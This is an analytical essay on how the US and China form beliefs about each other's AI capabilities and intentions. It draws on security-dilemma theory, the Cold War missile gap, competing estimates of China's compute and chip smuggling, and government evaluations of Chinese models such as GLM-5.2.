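# How rival states form beliefs about each other's AI capabilities and intentions

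## Capabilities, intentions and beliefs about beliefs

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) act on estimates of one another's capabilities and intentions. American officials cannot count the chips in every Chinese data centre, for example, and Chinese officials do not hear what the US president and his advisers plan to do with the next generation of AI models. Each government collects what evidence it can, fills the gaps with assumptions, and then decides how fast to build, what to keep from the other side, and whether to seek an agreement to slow down. The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all of the strongest models, but allies, Russia and other states have to make the same kind of estimate.

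Rival states guess at both the capabilities and the intentions behind each other's AI programs. *Capability* is what a state's AI developers, military and agencies can do now, or could do soon with the resources they hold. *Intention* is what its leaders aim to do with AI, including whether they would accept limits if the rival did. The number of advanced AI chips Chinese companies own is a question of capability, while whether China's leaders would put off training a more powerful model if the United States did the same is a question of intention. Knowing one isn't enough to infer the other, since a country with enormous computing power may mostly want to sell software.

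States also form beliefs about each other's beliefs. If American officials judge that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by six months, they hold a *first-order belief*, which is one state's belief about another's capabilities or intentions. A Chinese official's guess that Washington thinks this is a *second-order belief*, the simplest kind of *higher-order belief*, or belief about a belief. The guess can be wrong even when the American judgement is right. Second-order beliefs matter because states act on what they believe, even when it is false, so Beijing needs to know what Washington believes to predict what it will do.

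The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024). Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do. Misperception is a faulty view of what it has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen, or about how far it trusts the other side. Their US-China example is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the House, which most Americans saw as consistent with existing policy and China saw as a significant escalation. A large new data centre could cause a similar disagreement if the country building it intends it for commercial use and its rival sees a military project.

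### The security dilemma

States can rarely protect themselves without alarming others. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the *security dilemma* as the situation in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. The others respond in kind, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted a fight. For example, a government might build a powerful AI system to find and repair weak points in its own computer networks. The same system could find weak points in a rival's networks, and the rival can't be sure it never will.

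Jervis argues that much of the damage comes from a mistaken belief about what the rival believes. A government knows that its own arms are defensive and assumes that the rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government concludes that only an aggressor would have objected. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation claiming to be the target of the new NATO treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." His remark did not allow for the possibility that the Soviet government was simply afraid.

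But some rivals are aggressors. Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, dealt with both possibilities, and an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, presents them as two models of how wars start. In the *spiral model*, a state punishes or threatens its rival in the hope of better behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or offended and behaves worse, so the state decides it was too mild and punishes harder. This model implies that the state should conciliate. In the *deterrence model*, a state makes concessions in the same hope. The rival concludes that pressure works, asks for more, and does not believe the state when it finally sets a limit. This model implies that the state should stand firm.

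Which advice is right depends mostly on what the rival wants, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. According to the handout, the rival's view of itself also matters. An aggressor that knows it is one will read a concession as weakness, but one that sincerely thinks its claims are fair may not, and threatening it may do more harm than good. Concessions are also more dangerous when they strengthen the rival for later disputes, as access to advanced chips probably would.

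The spiral and deterrence models can both explain the same behaviour. If Beijing answers American chip restrictions by spending more on its own chips, a believer in the spiral model will attribute the spending to fear, while a believer in deterrence will conclude that Beijing meant to overtake the United States all along. Jervis did not think that sensitivity to the security dilemma was a safe default. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War.

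### Restraint as a bet on the other side

A simple game shows exactly how beliefs matter. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers below are invented and show only how much one state likes each outcome. The rival's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

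Both states like mutual restraint best, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

Let *p* be the probability one state assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, since it earns 4 if the rival restrains and nothing if it races. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above 2/3. A state that is 80% confident its rival will restrain should therefore do the same, for an expected payoff of 3.2 rather than 2.8. At 50% confidence it should race, for 2.5 rather than 2, even though it would much prefer that neither state raced.

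The threshold depends on the payoffs. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and the arithmetic supports his view. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, perhaps because inspectors would catch a cheating rival before it got far, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

### When willingness is not enough

So far *p* has been a single number, but in practice a state has to base it on at least two judgements. One is whether the rival is willing to restrain, meaning that its own payoffs look like those in the table. Another is whether the rival trusts the first state enough to act on that willingness, since even a willing rival will race if it expects to restrain alone and get 0.

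Suppose each side is 80% sure that the other is willing to show restraint, which is well above the threshold of 2/3, but sees only an 80% chance that a willing rival trusts it enough to do so. The probability of restraint is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, just below the threshold. Racing is worth 2.64 and restraint 2.56. Both governments therefore race, even though each prefers mutual restraint and thinks the other probably does too, because neither is sure enough that the other trusts it. Each can then cite the other's racing as proof that its doubts were justified.

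One could keep multiplying, with a further discount for what they think we think they think. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper by the American economist Thomas Schelling for the research organisation RAND, examines the temptation to do so. The essay reappears in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), where it opens with a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot out of fear. Schelling asked whether this kind of reasoning could lead rational people to disaster.

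His answer was mostly no, so long as both players know the basic risks. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each player has a 20% chance of attacking for no good reason, and both know it, holding back is still worth 0.64, against 0.4 for striking first, so neither chooses to strike. If the known risk from either player rises above 50%, the other should strike, and both do. In both cases, further reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks doesn't change the decision.

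That is a real objection to the 0.64 calculation. If both governments knew that each was 80% sure of the other's willingness, each could see that 0.8 is enough. Provided they also expected each other to choose the outcome that both prefer, the second 80% would have nothing to rest on. The example therefore works only when trust is private. Between rival governments it usually is: neither publishes a frank estimate of the other's intentions, and neither has much reason to believe the other's public assurances. (An act too expensive for a hostile state to imitate, known as a *costly signal*, may say more.)

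Schelling also found a case in which fear does compound. A government worried about surprise attack may set its warning system to react to weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and makes its own system more sensitive too. The chance of an attack rises on both sides even though neither has decided to attack.

Theorists disagree about how often states that only want security fall into conflict this way. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who formalized the spiral model, concluded that such cases probably make up a small share of actual conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that his result comes from a game played only once. In their repeated version, if a state cannot tell when its rival has misread one of its actions, a single misreading can trap both sides in conflict, with substantial probability even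 when misreadings are very rare. If both sides can see that a misreading has occurred, cooperation eventually returns.

All of this assumes that both sides most want mutual restraint. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint should race, because it gets 5 instead of 4. Beliefs about the rival therefore no longer matter if the states play only once. Jervis points out that they matter again if the states expect to keep playing indefinitely.

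Much of the argument about AI races is implicitly about whether that number is 3 or 5. A leader who expects the winner to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all other states, will put the number high. Judging a rival's intentions then roughly means judging which number the rival has in mind. The spiral model suits a rival whose number is 3, but one whose number is 5 will race however much anyone reassures it.

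### The missile gap, 1957–61

The best-documented case of a government misjudging a rival's arsenal comes from the early Cold War. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Later estimates were lower but still far too high. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA, compares the February 1960 forecast with the numbers that analysts worked out afterwards.

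| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual | Forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was too high by a factor of at least 35. Yet the Americans knew the missile rather well. They monitored its test launches, and an expert panel got the weights of the missile and its warhead about right. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that he and his colleagues had reasonably firm evidence on testing and performance, but that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too serious to say nothing.

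The estimates of Soviet ICBM numbers therefore rested largely on a belief about intention. The estimators assumed that Soviet leaders valued ICBMs highly and would deploy them in a large, steady build-up. American analysts later concluded that Moscow had decided in about 1958 to field only a handful of its cumbersome first model and continue developing a better one. Nobody in Washington knew of that decision. The U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the estimators had reason to think that a failure to find missile sites did not show that there were none.

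The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, hoping Americans would believe it. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact, and his strategy worked for two years.

The Americans quickly corrected their belief in a missile gap once they had the evidence. Their Corona satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. According to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, the first successful satellite yielded more usable pictures of Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the gap was a hoax. His word alone did not settle the matter, because the Americans needed proof that the launchers did not exist, and only photographs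 of the places where they might stand could supply it. By September they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas. The new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961, State Department edition), cut the estimated Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too many.

By then Washington had been reacting for four years. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 prompted the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It is unclear how much of this was due to the forecasts, since Sputnik alone would have frightened Congress, and the CIA paper maintains that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down the U-2 that Francis Gary Powers was flying over the Soviet Union in search of missile sites, which ended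 the overflights. The United States had deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and from about then the missile gap probably favoured it.

### Whose beliefs?

The United States government held several beliefs about the missile gap at once, so "the United States believed" is only a convenient shorthand. In the estimate of August 1960, the director of the CIA favoured a forecast of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Air Force argued for 700 and the Army and Navy for 200. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes from the departments.

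Budget interests explain part of the spread. The armed services expected the estimates to affect their shares of the defence budget, and the highest figures came from the Air Force, which ran the bombers and stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. But the services also disagreed about Soviet intentions. Air Force intelligence thought that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, while most of the others thought it would settle for less. The agencies also did not always work from the same evidence. The CIA paper says that they shared all of it, but Parkinson and Potter describe a technical committee that had to demand the Air Force's closely held list of suspected launch sites. These accounts come from the CIA, which won the argument, but its director's estimate of 400 was further from the truth than the Army and Navy's 200.

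Outside the agencies, senators who opposed the administration used leaked intelligence against it, and experts from companies such as Hughes Aircraft sat on the panel that advised the CIA. Judgments about a rival's AI also involve leaders, intelligence agencies, militaries, advisers and companies, each with its own information and its own reasons to find the rival more or less alarming. Companies play a larger part than they did in 1960 because they build the models and own most of the computing power. A chip maker that hopes to sell to China and a laboratory that wants government help with its data centres may describe Chinese progress differently, and officials who depend on them for technical knowledge will hear both accounts.

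## Estimating a rival's computing power

Computing power, or *compute*, is the part of a rival's AI capability that outsiders can count best, because research talent and software ideas leave much less evidence. China's AI chips are also easier to count than Soviet missiles were. A few companies design the processors that train and run AI models, and they depend on a few factories and memory makers. Most of these companies are publicly traded and must report their revenue. The chips go into large data centers that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Even so, two careful public estimates of China's compute differ by a factor of almost three.

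Because chips vary in power, most analysts count in *H100-equivalents* (H100e). One H100e is the power of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia started shipping in 2022. To convert another chip, they divide its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US rules on exports to China, counts as about 0.15 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, which can matter as much as arithmetic. The H20, for example, is arguably better than the H100 for running a finished model.

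### Adding up supply and demand

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses two methods. In the first article, Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips that Chinese companies can get from every source.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
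| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Figures for legal imports are the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts. Nvidia also made special versions of its chips for China, including the H20, so Zakaria could treat H20 sales as Chinese purchases. He had to guess China's share of sales of the earlier A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. The total can rise quickly. The American think tank IFP reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 of its stronger H200 chips for China by early March 2026, then paused while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so that batch would add more than half to the computing power China had bought legally.

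Chinese companies rent chips in data centres outside China, which US rules have generally allowed. These rented chips are the largest item in the estimate and the one with the weakest evidence. Zakaria estimated the size of the known clusters, including a big one in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and then multiplied to allow for clusters nobody has found. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him. Rented compute is also less dependable, because the provider or its government can cut off access.

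In the second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino works backwards from what Chinese AI systems do. He estimates that serving users, from chatbots to video surveillance, keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Because chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, the work needs about 431,000 of them. Training takes another 298 million chip-hours a year, which requires about 128,000 more chips if each works four months a year at 80% of capacity, or 2,336 hours. The minimum needed for both is therefore about 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, because others are in transit, waiting for installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives a total of about 2.8 million H100e bought.

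The match with Zakaria's total is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on Corvino's assumption that 20% of the chips are in use. At 10% his estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to count some idle time twice. His 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting between requests or training runs, and his 20% allows for them again. The compute at work averages about 271,000 H100e over the year, and dividing that by 0.2 gives only about 1.4 million.

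Corvino's estimate depends partly on a guess about motives. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. Corvino multiplies this figure by 1.5 because he thinks Chinese developers want to look efficient and to understate how many chips they need. He may well be right, but a similar assumption about Moscow's aims inflated the missile-gap forecasts.

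### Five per cent or 2.8 million

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and data centres behind AI, gives a much smaller figure. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That was a little over 1 million H100 equivalents, out of a world total of about 20 million.

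Most of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate and Zakaria's comes from what each one counts. Epoch AI leaves out rented compute, smuggled chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Zakaria includes all three, and readers can subtract each from his figures in turn.

| | H100e |
|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's total | 2.84 million |
| Without compute rented abroad | 1.82 million |
| Without smuggled chips as well | 1.36 million |
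| Without Chinese makers other than Huawei | 1.16 million |
| Epoch AI's figure | a little over 1 million |

Different definitions therefore account for about 1.7 million of the roughly 1.8 million difference between the two counts. This doesn't show that either count is right, since Zakaria took his Huawei figures and most of his legal import figures from Epoch AI's data.

An official estimating what China could keep running after a complete break with the United States should leave out the rented chips, but one estimating what Chinese developers can use this year should include them. In October 2026 Epoch AI published another count of where chips end up, based on customs records and Chinese production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the shares since 2022 at about 10% in China and 72% in the United States. An official could therefore reasonably quote either 5% or 10% for China from Epoch AI.

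### Smuggled chips

Smugglers try to leave no records, so analysts have to estimate the total from the cases that were discovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI made one estimate from the point where smuggled chips leave the legal supply chain and another from the point where they reach buyers in China.

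The estimate of diversion starts from public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e. Neither case proves that all of those chips reached China.

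Epoch AI therefore discounts the allegations for error and for chips that never arrived. It then divides by the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody knows. Using detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%) as guides, it chooses a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%. At 25%, each chip in a known case represents four smuggled chips. At 10% it represents ten, and at 80%, 1.25. The median result is 530,000 H100e.

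At the other end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for American newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Sales per seller are much less certain, and Epoch's range for a typical seller is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch also adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives a median estimate of 700,000.

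The combined range is narrower than the range from either end because the model averages the two estimates as if their errors were independent. Both estimates draw on some of the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. Other estimates offer limited support because they are not fully independent. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria used their figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used their method for counting sellers. Single cases can also change the results substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case.

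According to Epoch AI, the alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which puts the legal and domestic total at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. If the allegations are right, smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the compute inside China.

| Smuggled (H100e) | Legal and domestic | Total in China | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
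| 290,000 | 1.2 million | 1.49 million | 19% |
| 660,000 | 1.2 million | 1.86 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

So smuggling could be a side channel, or it could have supplied more than legal imports and Chinese factories put together.

Trade records provide a separate check, because the exports one country records to another should roughly equal the imports the other records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as two customs services classifying the same goods differently, but false paperwork would also produce this pattern. In October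 2026, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* described servers that someone had declared as electric components before sending them on to another Asian country. That shipment was worth about 0.4% of the gap.

Investigators also search records for the chips by name. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that studies illicit networks, combined six months of Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade and company data. It warns that its tally almost certainly understates the total because it includes only chips that a document explicitly mentions. Other evidence shows that a market exists, but not how large it is. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong, but their claims don't prove that they delivered any. In November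 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Those could come from smuggled chips or from chips that a Chinese company rented legally in another country.

### Looking from above

Satellite images can help with single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with a model of how much power cooling equipment can support. The cooling equipment shows roughly how much heat the building can get rid of, and therefore how much electricity its computers can use, in this case about 170 megawatts. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers that from company statements and from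 which chips Huawei had available.

Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. If both estimates are right, Colossus 2 alone has about as much compute as China had legally bought or made by the end of 2025.

Examining sites one by one is a poor way to estimate a whole country's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a worldwide list of large AI clusters that covered only an estimated 10–20% of total capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used similar data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters. Partial coverage similarly limited the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

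### How many chips does Huawei make?

Huawei makes more than three-quarters of China's domestic compute by Zakaria's count, but published estimates of its 2025 output differed by a factor of four. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put Huawei's output at 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and called the 200,000 figure significantly off the mark.

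Stockpiles make a rival's AI chips hard to count. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2.9 million logic dies for Huawei in violation of export controls, and an estimate based only on what Chinese factories could produce would have left them out. China also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung delivered 7 million of them in December 2024, in the month between Washington's announcement of new controls and the date they took effect.

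Patel and colleagues used the memory supply to estimate how many chips Huawei could make. Each 910C chip needs eight stacks of memory, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. They expected that stock to run out around the end of 2025. They also expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce perhaps 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They therefore predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless it could smuggle in more memory.

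Huawei's chip production seems to have risen despite a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Chinese-made HBM accounts for only about 240,000 of those chips, close to the SemiAnalysis forecast. But Huawei designed a new chip that probably uses slower and more plentiful memory, and Epoch AI expects it to make 750,000 of them. The remaining chips use memory that was stockpiled earlier or smuggled. Counting the scarcest component gives a reliable upper limit on a rival's production only if the rival can't redesign its product to use less of that component.

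Huawei produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's compute under both low and high estimates of its chip production. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce less than 3% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025 if it made 400,000 chips, and about 5% if it made 800,000, which he chose as a deliberately aggressive assumption. The higher number is now Epoch AI's main estimate for 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100 equivalents from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia, a ratio of less than 4%. The real ratio may be lower, because Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers got only about 60% of an H100's performance from a 910C, while Zakaria's figures count it as 77%.

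The published numbers also depend on one another. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That range is similar to what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 and far below their figure of 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI bases its Huawei volumes on other analysts' work, according to its *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, so its figure of 800,000 does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

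A low estimate of China's computing power suits the officials who run export controls, because it implies that the controls are working. Nvidia benefits from a high estimate, which implies that China can manage without American chips and that withholding them would lose Nvidia sales without holding China back. According to McGuire, who opposed the decision, concern about Huawei as a competitor was part of the reason the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. But one can't reliably infer an analyst's policy position from their estimate, or the reverse. Patel and colleagues published the highest figure and still wanted tighter controls on memory. Similarly, a high estimate of smuggling can support either stricter enforcement or the view that enforcement is hopeless.

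### China's official total

In April 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a *South China Morning Post* report carried by The Star in Malaysia, compared this figure with the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of Chinese compute.

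The comparison mixes two measures. The ministry counts calculations on 16-bit numbers, as CGTN (2026) notes, while the Top500 uses a much more demanding standard. The newspaper itself estimated that the total would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops by the Top500's standard. That is still about 400 to 700 times what China has on the list, but the Top500 ranks individual machines rather than counting all of a country's computing power, and China has stopped submitting its best machines.

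The same method would make the United States look secretive. An H100 performs about a thousand trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so an exaflop on the ministry's scale equals roughly 1,000 H100s. Five American companies own the equivalent of about 14 million H100s, or 14,000 exaflops. That is almost 8,000 times the 1.8 exaflops of El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list.

The conversion also allows a fairer comparison of the official figure with outside estimates. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the total for the end of 2025 as 1,590 exaflops, or about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for chips inside China, including smuggled ones, is about 1.9 million, and Zakaria's is 1.8 million. The official total is slightly below both estimates, so it doesn't reveal computing power that outsiders had missed. The rough match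 may be partly coincidence, since a single total doesn't show which chips the ministry counted or whether they work well.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gave China's AI computing capacity as 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, which would mean it grew almost eighteenfold in a year. But Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, notes that an earlier national target of 300 exaflops was for 32-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do much more slowly. Much of the apparent growth probably comes from a change of unit. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports a Chinese official's figure of 177% growth for the year to June 2026, a little less than a threefold rise.

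Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) also reports that computing facilities nationwide had a utilization rate of 71.4% at the end of June 2026. Corvino assumed 20%. If the official rate applied to AI chips and measured the same thing as Corvino's, his demand-side method would give about 780,000 H100e instead of 2.8 million. However, the official rate covers all kinds of computing and may well measure something else, which nobody can determine from the published number.

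### How China can count American compute

Chinese analysts have a much easier task, because American technology companies report their spending on data centres and chip makers report their sales. From such reports, Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. New estimates appear within weeks. In early November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, had shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones.

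The United States publishes no national total, so anyone in Beijing who wants one has to add up each company's computing power or rely on someone else's estimate. Chinese figures can make the gap look small. Li quotes Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who said in September 2026 that the United States had 46% of the world's computing capacity and China 21%. That ratio is about two to one, compared with seven to one in Epoch AI's count of where AI chips end up. Wu's figures cover computing capacity in general, which probably includes ordinary servers, so both ratios could be correct. But a Chinese leader who took Wu's figures as a measure of AI strength would think China was much closer to the United States than Epoch AI's count indicates. What China's intelligence agencies tell the leadership is not public.

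Company accounts don't reveal classified government systems, and they rarely show how a developer divides its compute between building new models and serving customers. Outsiders are starting to estimate that division. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents figures for the compute that five leading developers, including OpenAI, use for research, training and running their models.

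## Judging a rival's AI models

American analysts in 1960 knew roughly how well the Soviet missile flew but not how many there were. AI models pose the opposite problem. They can be copied almost for free, so the number of copies a country can run depends on its chips, and the open question is how good the model is. Outsiders can often find out by trying it. China's leading developers publish the trained parameters, or *weights*, of many of their best models, so anyone, including a rival government, can download and test these *open-weight models*.

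Governments can also look at *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks that give each model a score. But developers choose which of their own scores to publish, and test questions can leak into training data, so a model may do well partly because it was trained on the answers. Technical papers explain how developers built a model and sometimes what the training cost. For unreleased models, governments depend on espionage and hints from companies. What intelligence agencies have learned that way is not public.

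### How the United States tests Chinese models

The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In the first, published in September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. Two months later, it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models.

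CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method in detail. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai could neither see the questions nor substitute a different model. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It then ran nine benchmarks in hacking, programming, science and mathematics. One of them, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train on it.

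Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. The gap was wider on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Across all its tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which the American company OpenAI had released in December 2025. That put the Chinese model roughly six months behind.

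DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. When CAISI (2026) tested V4 on its own set of benchmarks, the closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not select them based on V4's results.

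There is still reason to be careful with CAISI's results, because its job includes advancing American leadership in AI, and a finding that Chinese models are behind suits the US government. The best check is testing by another organization. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and found, as CAISI had, that it was comparable on short tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

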